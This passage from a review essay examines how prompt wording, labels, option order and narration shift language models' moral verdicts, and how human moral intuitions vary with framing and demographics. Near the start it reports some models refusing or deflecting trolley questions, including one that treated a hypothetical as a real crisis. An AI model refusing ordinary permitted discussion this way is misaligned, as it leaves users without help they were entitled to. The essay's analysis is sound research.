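In the switch case, the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared when the prompt described the case or asked about permissibility. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the answers more consistent across prompts, not more utilitarian.

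GPT-4o-mini is a weaker counterexample than its 100% "yes" rate suggests. Himmelreich also asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", where "yes" means the user should leave it alone, and GPT-4o-mini still said "yes" 91% of the time. Huang's formulas give it a stance of 1.00 + 0.09 − 1 = 0.09, which is close to neutral, and a bias towards "yes" of 0.91. They give o3-mini a stance of 1.00 and a bias of 0.

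### What the refusals explain

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's 14% to safety training that makes the model avoid answering when a user asks "Should I…?" about a killing. GPT-4o refused outright in 21% of its replies to the original prompt and discussed the dilemma without choosing in another 48%. A researcher who reports only the share of "yes" answers treats all these replies as rejections of the action.

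Some refusals were clearly unrelated to the moral question. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, o1-mini responded to the footbridge prompt as if it described a real crisis 28 times, directing the user to mental health services.

Refusals are only part of the explanation. GPT-4o gave 31 clear answers to the original prompt on 14 March, and 17 of them were "no". The full description also included the words "Should I pull the lever?", yet every answer to it was "yes", so asking for advice does not by itself cause refusals. When Himmelreich asked "Should *you* pull the lever?", GPT-4o never refused, but it said no in 59% of replies and yes in 38%. The four models therefore agree on some versions of the question, but GPT-4o's answer varies with the wording even when it does not refuse.

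Asking whether an act is permissible also changes the question's meaning as well as its format, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. People draw this distinction too. Far more of Lanteri and colleagues' respondents called diverting the trolley acceptable than obligatory. So part of GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99% could be a reasonable response to a different question. That explanation does not apply to the rise to 100% when the prompt described the case, because the question was still what the user should do.

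### What survived in the footbridge case

The contrast between the two kinds of model held up better in the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini endorsed pushing the man in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. The reasoning models had mostly refused to answer the original prompt (86% of replies for o3-mini and 55% for o3), which hid this contrast. Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" cut those refusals to 52% and 28%, and most of the replies that replaced them were "no".

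Himmelreich calls the footbridge finding partially confirmed, which seems right. When asked whether pushing was permissible, o3 answered no in 88% of replies, while GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, answered yes most often. There were only two reasoning and two non-reasoning models, all from one company, so other differences in training could also explain the contrast.

Calling a "yes" in any of these tests "utilitarian" may overstate what it shows. Himmelreich cites research in which people who endorsed such sacrifices tended towards self-centred attitudes rather than impartial concern for everyone's good.

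### Different answers nine days apart

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of replies on 5 March and 14% on 14 March. The prompt, settings and dated model version were identical on both days. Allowing for sampling error, the true fall was between about 9 and 24 percentage points. The rate barely changed across the four quarters of the first session's requests.

The main change was that replies without a clear answer rose from 49% on the first date to 69% on the second. Among clear answers, the share that endorsed pulling the lever fell from 59% to 45%, but the second figure comes from 31 answers, so the difference could be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model, but did not record the identifier that might have shown one.

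Huang found similar drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks. People also change their minds, but no company can alter every person in a sample at once without telling the researcher, as it can with a model. A model's name and version therefore do not fully identify what a researcher tested, so results also need the date of testing.

### Driving dilemmas with unbalanced options

The second claim came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million choices about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Takemoto (2024, *The moral machine experiment on large language models*) gave written versions of these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all released by mid-2023. In one example, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman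 and boy in the car. Takemoto labelled the outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked the models which was better.

Takemoto generated up to 50,000 such dilemmas per model, varying nine attributes, including age, sex, species, the number of people and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. For each attribute, a score measured how much more often the model spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other attributes. A score of 0.5 for species would mean the model spared humans 50 percentage points more often than pets. Most of the models spared humans more often than pets and larger groups more often than smaller ones, as people do, but GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger than people's.

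Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that Takemoto's program had not distributed the attributes evenly between the two cases. Choosing Case 1 favoured the larger group in 75% of dilemmas about numbers. It also usually favoured pets over humans, the old over the young, and men over women. Passengers always appeared under one case label and pedestrians under the other, and swerving and driving straight on were also always under separate labels.

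A model that ignored the text could therefore appear to have moral preferences. Suppose it chooses Case 1 with probability *q*, whatever the dilemma says. Its apparent preference for larger groups is then

[0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*)] − [0.25*q* + 0.75(1 − *q*)] = *q* − 0.5

A model that always chose Case 1 would score 0.5, and one that always chose Case 2 would score −0.5. For an attribute with a total imbalance, the scores would be 1 and −1.

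The size of this error depends on how strongly a model favours a label. In Oh and Demberg's repetition of the original test, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. If that slight preference was the same in every dilemma, it would add only 0.03 to the score for larger groups. But when Oh and Demberg changed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Because of the imbalance, this preference for a letter reversed nearly all the model's apparent moral preferences.

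### Relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)"

Oh and Demberg then generated new dilemmas with the attributes balanced. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time and showed almost no preference on many attributes. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had preferences on several attributes, though many differed substantially from Takemoto's results.

Four of the models received every dilemma in 16 versions, which combined eight layouts with the two sets of labels. Some layouts swapped the options or put bars between parts of the prompt. The table shows how many answers differed from those to the original version, counting only valid answers.

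| Model | Labels changed to (A) and (B) | Options swapped | Bars added | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 12% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 11% | 12.6% |

Some of these answers would have changed even without a new layout, because the models drew their answers partly at random. The column for added bars gives a rough upper limit on how often that happened. Relabelling changed answers clearly more often than this limit in Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B, but only slightly more often in Llama 3 8B.

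Swapping the options changed 78% of Mistral's choices, while swapping only the labels changed 10%. These figures fit a preference for whichever option comes first. Oh and Demberg attribute the result to a preference for a label, but a model that always chose "Case 1" would have changed its choice in both tests. Researchers therefore need to separate labels from positions, as Huang did with the word "no" and its place in the prompt.

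To test whether any single preference was stable, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas for each of six attributes, with the two groups in each dilemma differing only in that attribute. They compared the answer to the original version with two answers to an altered layout, one under each set of labels, and counted a dilemma as flipped unless all three agreed. Random answers would count as flipped 75% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average flip rate was 16% for humans against pets and 22% for larger against smaller groups, but 59% for age and for fitness, and 70% for sex.

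Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in such dilemmas, but the evidence for Llama 3.1 70B does not support so broad a claim. The prompt forces a choice, so a model with no preference between killing a man and killing a woman has to choose on some other basis, such as the option's label. Many people would consider that indifference correct. The model's choices were much more consistent on numbers and species, where most people have a clear view.

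A control experiment, in which one option killed pedestrians and the other killed nobody, helps to tell whether a model is indifferent between the options or is failing to follow the question. Llama 3.1 70B spared the pedestrians in 99.7% of cases with the original labels and 97.7% with letters. Llama 2 spared them in 91% of cases with the original labels but only 53% with letters, which is about chance, so its answers under the letter labels were not evidence of any moral view.

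### The larger Moral Machine studies

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), which appeared a month after Oh and Demberg's paper, reported results for 52 models, including versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. It measured how far each model was from human preferences by the Euclidean distance between the model's nine scores and the human ones. A version of GPT-4 was closest, at a distance of 0.6. The three 70-billion-parameter Llama models were at 0.7 to 0.8, and the smallest Gemma 2 model was at 2.0. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to human preferences (a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance).

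Ahmad and Takemoto followed the earlier method for generating dilemmas and do not mention balancing the cases. If the cases were still unbalanced, the distances they report between model and human judgements partly measure how strongly a model favours one label. In Oh and Demberg's tests, the largest open model depended least on labels, so larger models could look more human for a reason unrelated to morality.

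This doubt applies especially to Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose early versions scored −0.7 for sparing pedestrians over passengers and whose later version scored 0.7. Oh and Demberg found this attribute completely tied to the labels, so an update that changed which label the model favoured could produce the same swing. Running both versions with the cases swapped would show whether it did.

The same question applies to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), which used the earlier papers' procedures on 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 21% smaller distance from human preferences, and models that reasoned were closer still.

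### Which of these changes affect people

People are sensitive to option order as well as scenario order. *GYROval* (2026) summarises research reporting that people favour options near the top of a list when they read it and near the end when they hear it.

Models have no such common direction. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in tests that included moral questions, but GPT-5-mini favoured the first-listed option by 16 percentage points when it restated its view openly and the last-listed one by 23 points when it answered yes or no. Researchers also disagree about whether position or label matters more. *GYROval* cites a study in which 43 models favoured the letter A even when the options were in random order. *GYROval* adds that telling a model about the shuffling, or asking it to reason step by step, does not remove the bias. The remedy, as in survey research,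 is to present the options in every order.

The other changes have weaker human counterparts or none:

- People distinguish what is permissible from what someone should do, so they would also answer those two questions differently.
- Someone who knows the switch case well should not need a description of it, though a newcomer would.
- Oh and Demberg cite research in which typing errors shifted models' survey answers, although people are known to be robust to them. A change from "Case 1" to "(A)" seems similarly trivial, but they did not test it on people.

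None of these studies gave people the same set of altered prompts, so they cannot show how much larger the effects are in models.

### Whether a ranking remains after balancing

Averaging a model's answers across both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but the resulting moral judgements may still be incoherent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for coherence by checking whether models' judgements were transitive. A model would fail this test if it judged setting traps to kill stray cats worse than painting graffiti on a courthouse, the graffiti worse than an ambassador's joke about his own country, and the joke worse than the traps. No ranking can fit all three verdicts.

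Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. They used seven kinds of wrong, such as physical cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. At each level, they asked the models which wrong was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs, presenting every pair in both orders. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, so none of the variation came from random sampling.

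The judgements formed 60 sets, one for each combination of model, severity level and order. In 36 sets (60%), the more probable verdicts fitted a single ranking, whereas random verdicts would do so just 0.24% of the time. Only eight of these sets had a probability of at least 90% for the verdict on every pair.

Much of that structure may come from position, however. If the wrongs always appear in the same relative order, a model that always picks the first one produces a perfect ranking, which reverses when the order does. Gemini's judgements at the fifth severity level came close to this. Its ranking in one order ran from physical cruelty (worst) to disloyalty (least bad), and reversing the order reversed the ranking except for two neighbouring items.

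Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of contradictions in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. The count includes both Gemini's reversal and minor changes, such as GPT-5.2 swapping only the fifth and sixth of its seven wrongs at the first level. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with identical results in both orders at three of the six levels.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six levels, every model except Llama 4 produced a ranking, with physical cruelty worst and disloyalty least bad. They call this an artefact of averaging and report that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate sets. That is a mistake for GPT-5.2, because their results show the same ranking in both orders at the fourth level. Their warning is fair for the other models. If a model judges one wrong to be worse 90% of the time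 in one order and 30% in the other, the 60% average looks like a mild preference, even though changing the order reverses which wrong the model usually judges worse.

The averages combine results across both orders and severity levels, so they do not show how many rankings would stay the same if only the effect of order were removed. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical cruelty worst and disloyalty least bad. But people rated the examples of physical cruelty as more wrong than the examples of disloyalty at every severity level. The agreement may therefore show only that the models can tell a more serious wrong from a less serious one, not that they rank cruelty above disloyalty as such.

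## Telling the story in the first or third person

A researcher can present the switch case as a choice facing "you" or a stranger called John. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, argued that people hold others to different moral standards than they would apply to themselves in the same situation. They gave each undergraduate one version and asked whether it was permissible to throw the switch. Of those who read about themselves, 65% said yes, compared with 90% of those who read about John.

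Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether philosophers show the same bias. Their first case comes from a 1973 book by philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams. A visitor arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to kill twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain says that if the visitor shoots one villager, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier will kill all twenty. The visitor was either "you" or "Jim", and respondents said whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot. In a second experiment, philosophers judged the switch case that Nadelhoffer and Feltz had used.

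| Question | Respondents | Yes, about "you" | Yes, about Jim or John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is throwing the switch permissible? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Is throwing the switch permissible? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| Is shooting one villager obligatory? | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Is shooting one villager obligatory? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |

Undergraduates said yes more often about the stranger than about themselves, and philosophers did the opposite. Tobia and colleagues present this as a challenge to the expertise defence because the philosophers were biased too.

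But the samples were small. The undergraduates' percentages in the shooting case fit 4 people out of 21 and 10 out of 19, so the true gap could be from about 5 to 60 points. Later tests did not find the effect. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Nadelhoffer and Feltz's study, in 2018, which failed. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, writing for Daily Nous, describe a large study of moral philosophers and laypeople that included the same kind of comparison, and conclude that the difference is "probably a non-effect in both groups".

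The four gaps in the table are among the 30 significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey of framing experiments. Removing them raises the average share of judgements that stayed the same only from 80% to 81%, so her overall estimate hardly depends on whether the effect is real.

### Whether it matters who acts

Tobia and colleagues treat who performs an act as morally irrelevant. Hardly any moral theory permits you to do something that it forbids everyone else to do, so someone who thinks John may throw the switch should think that she may too. Sinnott-Armstrong takes the same view.

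Demaree-Cotton is highly sceptical of it. A respondent knows a lot about herself and almost nothing about Jim. When she is the agent, she can fill in her own motives, how the killing would affect her afterwards and whether she could carry it out. If those facts affect what she ought to do, she can give different answers about herself and Jim without contradicting herself.

Tobia and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, in which philosophers believe they act from better motives than ordinary people like Jim. They reply that its defenders would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that the belief is usually true. They also cite research suggesting that ethicists behave no more ethically than other people.

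Demaree-Cotton's argument suits some questions better than others. Motives clearly affect how much blame a participant would deserve, and the prospect of lasting trauma might affect whether she is obligated to kill. It is harder to see how either would make throwing the switch permissible for John but not for her. Her ability to carry out the act can't explain the difference in the switch case, because the vignette states that throwing the switch will definitely save the five. The argument also needs an extra assumption to explain why philosophers and undergraduates shifted in opposite directions, since both groups know themselves better than they know Jim.

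### Rewriting disputes from a forum

The largest test of narration in language models changes who tells the story but keeps the same agent. Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva reported it in March 2026 in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, so the models were less likely to have trained on them.

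GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody, or ask for more information. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in 11 ways:

- Three surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant sentence, for instance about the weather.
- Two rewrites, which the paper classes as changes of point of view, took out the forum's slang. One ended by asking "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the story neutrally, calling the narrator "the main person".
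- Six persuasion cues each added a sentence that might make the narrator look worse or better, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions without changing the story. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into a system message (a separate text that the model receives before the user's message), or sent the story with no instructions.

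The table shows how often a verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
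| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The paper concludes that the instructions mattered more than the story's wording, but the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. The last three columns come from 100 posts, chosen to include the four kinds of blame verdict equally often. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of verdicts that were likely to flip under any change.

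The 55% is also partly measurement error. Without instructions the models replied in free text, and the model that sorted these replies into the five verdicts agreed with human raters only about half the time. It was much better at identifying whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. By this simpler measure, removing the instructions in a larger sample changed 775 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator, and only 100 the other way. Chatbots are therefore more likely to clear the narrator when a user just tells her story than when a researcher asks for a verdict on the same story.

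### How much surface noise the models withstood

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that the flips after surface edits are within the models' ordinary inconsistency. When a model judged the same post three times, its verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases, slightly more than the 7.5% that flipped after a surface edit.

That comparison overstates how many flips are due to chance. The 8.3% counts a post if any of three verdicts differs, but a flip compares only one new verdict with the usual one. If a model alternates between two verdicts on a post, one new verdict will differ from the usual one only a third to two-thirds as often as a set of three will include a disagreement. Chance alone would then flip roughly 3% to 6% of verdicts. For GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, it would flip 1% to 3%, whereas 7.3% flipped after surface edits.

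Surface edits therefore probably changed some verdicts, though not all of these edits were trivial. One removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a dispute about body image. The models' verdicts were still much more stable under surface edits than under changes in point of view.

### A "first-person" rewrite of a first-person story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models use the way a story is told as a clue to the social situation behind it. A chatty first-person account and a formal third-person one can contain the same facts but resemble different parts of the training text. Adding a sentence about the weather doesn't change the story's style, so if this explanation is right, it should have little effect.

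Only one of the two point-of-view rewrites changed the grammatical person. The original posts were already in the first person, and the "first-person" rewrite kept them that way. For example, it turned "AITA" (the forum's abbreviation of its name) "for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" These rewrites flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person retelling. Most of the apparent effect of point of view therefore occurred even without a change in point of view.

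Much of the effect must have another cause, and the answer labels are an obvious candidate. For the original posts, the models chose from the forum's own verdicts, such as "You're the Asshole" and "Everyone Sucks Here". For the rewrites, they chose from labels such as "At Fault" and "Everyone At Fault". This changes the question, because someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole. The milder labels could explain why the models blamed everyone more often after the rewrites, but not why they also blamed nobody more often.

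The third-person retellings also involved more rewriting, since they alter almost every sentence, while the instructions for the surface edits asked for small changes. A fairer test would use the same labels throughout and compare a first-person paraphrase with a third-person one. The six-point difference between the two rewrites is the closest available estimate of the effect of changing the narrator. It could be too low if the two rewrites flipped different verdicts.

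### Which flips a change of narrator could excuse

Demaree-Cotton's argument does not apply directly to these disputes, because every version is about the same person's conduct. But a related argument does apply. People who describe their own quarrels have a motive to leave out whatever makes them look bad, so a careful judge might trust a first-person account less than a neutral one.

This could excuse some of the flips after the third-person retelling, especially where the verdict depends on whether the narrator is believable. The retelling also removed information. Gemini had instructions to use neutral language, which can hide a narrator's remorse or contempt. In one example, "he gave me his old gaming chair" became a gift from "their partner", which no longer reveals the giver's sex. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even rewrites meant to preserve content can change how intentional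 an act seems, and that this can matter morally.

Many of the flips after persuasion cues are excusable for a similar reason. A narrator who admits that she has reacted this way before gives evidence about her conduct. Other cues are harder to treat as evidence. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. His confidence may make him less likeable, but he treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions.

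Neither argument justifies a flip caused by a remark about the weather or by moving the same instructions into a system message. They don't justify the flips after the "first-person" rewrite either, since the narrator had the same motive to be selective in both versions. The best defence of those flips is that the new labels changed the question.

Written-out reasoning did little to stop verdicts from changing between sets of instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3. All of these models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

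If the models were discounting self-serving accounts, a neutral retelling should have cleared the narrator more often, because the same defence would come from a more trustworthy source. Across the two point-of-view rewrites, 1,254 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, but 1,852 changed the other way. That would fit models that tend to favour whoever is telling the story. However, these totals are weak evidence for either explanation, because most of the original verdicts cleared the narrator, so more of them could change towards blame, and because one of the two rewrites kept the first person.

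### Asking people about the same rewritten posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask people to judge the rewritten disputes. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in eight, but the figures imply that only one rewrite was in both groups. So even careful readers may disagree about what a rewrite has changed. The forum's votes cannot show how people in general would judge the rewrites, because they cover only the original posts and come from users who chose to take part.

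A useful experiment would randomly assign each person one version of a dispute and give everyone the same answer labels. It would also ask how much they trusted the account and what they thought had happened. If people's verdicts stayed the same across versions while the models' verdicts shifted, the rewrites would probably have preserved what people consider relevant, and the models' shifts would be hard to justify.

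If people shifted as the models did, their other answers would help to explain why. A shift mainly where people trusted the neutral account more, or inferred different facts from it, would support the defence based on partiality. A shift without these differences would suggest that people and models share a framing effect, in which case the models would imitate people accurately in these disputes without judging them reliably.

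## Demographic differences in human moral intuitions

Experimenters cannot randomly assign people a nationality or a sex, as they can the wording of a case. When two demographic groups judge a case differently, the cause may therefore be something else that differs between them, such as schooling, language or how the researchers recruited them. Much of the early support for restrictionism nevertheless came from such comparisons. In 2001 the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people from different cultures disagreed about cases from the theory of knowledge. Wesley Buckwalter and Stich later reported differences between men's and women's judgements, including on moral cases.

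Restrictionists saw this as a threat to philosophical method. Where someone grew up has no obvious bearing on whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five. If a philosopher would have reached the opposite verdict had she grown up elsewhere, she needs some reason to think her own upbringing brought her closer to the truth than other people's.

### Thirty studies and a hundred

Several of these early findings failed to replicate. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Knobe argued that the intuitions of different demographic groups are far more alike than philosophers had come to believe. He cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants. Some found that a pattern first seen in Western adults also appeared in other cultures or in young children. Others repeated earlier comparisons and found no difference. For example,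 men and women gave similar answers to the trolley problem and to a case in which a shipwrecked sailor saves himself by pushing another man off a plank.

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, replied that Knobe had "cherry-picked" his evidence. Their table lists 100 studies by 205 researchers, all reporting a demographic difference, and Knobe's references include only four of the papers behind it. They give a total of over 40 million participants, which they call misleading. The total counts choices recorded by the Moral Machine as participants, and these make up almost all of it. Without the three largest studies, it falls to just over 93,000. The 2019 draft, which they summarised in *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* on Daily Nous, listed 90 studies with more than 75,000 participants.

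Neither list shows how common demographic differences are, because Stich and Machery included only studies that found a difference, and Knobe mainly cited studies that found similarity. A fair estimate would need studies chosen regardless of their results.

The table's length also overstates the evidence, because some entries are weak. Two are comparisons of philosophers and undergraduates by Tobia and colleagues, and later tests did not find the effect they reported. A third, a study of 8,778 participants, is listed as evidence of a sex difference, although its title describes moral judgements as "robust" across gender, education, politics and religion.

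About half of the 100 studies concern moral judgement, while most of Knobe's 30 concern knowledge, free will and similar topics. In a later reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe suggested that culture might influence moral intuitions more than other intuitions, because parents talk to their children about morality but hardly ever about puzzles in the theory of knowledge. His case for stability is therefore weakest on moral questions.

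### Chinese and Western answers to trolley cases

Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), in *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas*, surveyed 3,000 randomly selected people in the United States, Russia and China. In the switch case, 81% of American, 63% of Russian and 52% of Chinese respondents endorsed diverting the trolley. However, the Chinese version asked whether this was morally permissible, while the others asked whether the agent should do it. People are usually more willing to call an act permissible than to say someone should do it, so the difference in wording probably made the gap look smaller than it was, unless the Chinese phrase was more demanding than its English translation.

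Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, used real stakes. Participants at a British university watched a ball on a screen roll towards photographs of five children in a Ugandan orphanage. If the ball reached them, each child would lose a meal that the researchers had promised to fund. Clicking a switch sent the ball towards a photograph of a single child, who would lose a meal instead. Afterwards, participants used a nine-point scale to rate how right or wrong it was to switch. The percentages below include the neutral ratings.

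| | 45 British participants | 61 Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the switch | 80% | 49% |
| Rated switching right | 67% | 33% |
| Rated it neutral | 4% | 31% |
| Rated it wrong | 29% | 36% |

British and Chinese participants differed by 34 percentage points in how often they called switching right, but by only seven in how often they called it wrong. Gold and colleagues cite earlier evidence that East Asian respondents use the midpoint of a scale more than Westerners do, so part of the difference may come from how people use scales. When the researchers excluded neutral ratings, 70% of the British and 48% of the Chinese participants judged switching right, a small-to-medium effect.

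Differences in how people use rating scales cannot explain the difference in clicking. Slower decisions could explain it, because participants had only 11 seconds to decide, but the difference persisted in a second experiment that used written scenarios, had no time limit and let each group read in its own language.

Gold and colleagues describe two other comparisons. In one, Chinese and American ratings of 24 scenarios did not differ significantly. The other, run in English, found no difference among Chinese immigrants to the United States.

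Comparing the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the difference between East and West in trolley decisions. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the decisions of 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person for five, and Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in Asia.

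### Sex and age

*Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, men favoured the outcome 0.52 standard deviations more than women did. This difference is about the size of the average wording effect in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis before they corrected for publication bias. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen man would favour the outcome more than a randomly chosen woman about 64% of the time.

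Someone may reject killing one person to save others because they care little about the lives saved or because they strongly object to the killing. Friesdorf and colleagues estimated these two inclinations separately. Women's objections were stronger than men's by 0.57 standard deviations, while men's concern for outcomes was stronger by only 0.10. The researchers attribute the sex difference to emotional reactions to harm.

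This result is compatible with finding no sex difference in single cases. A score averaged over many dilemmas contains less noise than one answer, so the same underlying difference produces a larger effect size. For example, if a score averages ten dilemmas whose answers correlate at 0.2, an effect size of 0.52 on the score corresponds to about 0.28 on a typical dilemma. A study of one dilemma would need about 200 men and 200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so finding no difference in a smaller sample is weak evidence that judgements are stable across the sexes.

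The evidence on age is mixed. Stich and Machery's table includes two studies of age, with 4,134 and 9,337 participants, from a 2018 paper on whether sacrificing one person for several is becoming more acceptable. Awad and colleagues summarise recent data in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices rose steadily over several decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each additional year of age was associated with a rating of switching that was 0.21 points more favourable. However, most of those participants were in their early twenties and nobody's life was at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences between generations.

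### Differences in level and in pattern

One of Knobe's two main answers to Stich and Machery's table is that many of the studies concern personality or thinking style, which he had never claimed were irrelevant to intuitions. Roughly a quarter of the 100 studies concern only such traits. Stich and Machery included them deliberately, because a verdict that depends on someone's personality may be as suspect as one that depends on her culture. Removing them still leaves most of the table, including the studies of nationality, sex and age described above.

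His other answer is more important. A study can find a statistically significant difference between groups even though both groups respond to the cases in the same way. A group's level is how often it approves of an action, and its pattern is how its approval changes from case to case. These invented approval rates show the difference:

| Case | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 90% | 60% | 60% |
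| Loop | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Footbridge | 60% | 30% | 70% |

Approval in groups A and B differs by 30 points on every case, but both groups rank the cases in the same order. Group C agrees with B about the switch and loop cases but approves of pushing the man more than of diverting the trolley. Its pattern of approval differs from both other groups', although its average approval is closer to A's than B's average is.

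In all 42 countries that Awad and colleagues studied, participants were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%, but levels varied widely between countries. The size of the drop from the loop case to the footbridge case also differed between countries, even among those with large samples.

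Which kind of stability matters depends on the argument. A philosopher who asks why pushing the man seems worse than diverting the trolley relies on the pattern, so these results are somewhat reassuring for her. A philosopher whose argument assumes that pushing him is wrong relies on the level. In the table above, most of group B would accept that assumption and most of group A would not, although the two groups draw exactly the same contrasts.

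The contrast between the switch and footbridge cases, which philosophers have spent decades trying to explain, appears in every country, but perhaps only a minority of people in each country make it. Averaged across countries, 81% of people accept the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% accept it in the footbridge case. At least 30% must therefore accept it in the switch case and reject it in the footbridge case, to account for the gap. No more than 49% can do so, because only 49% reject it in the footbridge case.

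### From a group difference to unreliability

Suppose a yes-or-no moral question has one correct answer for everyone. If a proportion *p* of people answer yes, the proportion who are wrong is at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. For two groups of equal size taken together, this minimum depends only on the average of the proportions answering yes in each group.

The American and Chinese figures of 81% and 52% average 66.5%, so at least 33.5% of the verdicts are mistaken. The minimum would be the same if 66.5% of each group had approved and there were no cultural difference. The 29-point gap alone guarantees an error rate of only 14.5%, half the size of the gap. A gap would have to reach 90 points to guarantee Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% error rate, and none of the moral studies above found one close to that size.

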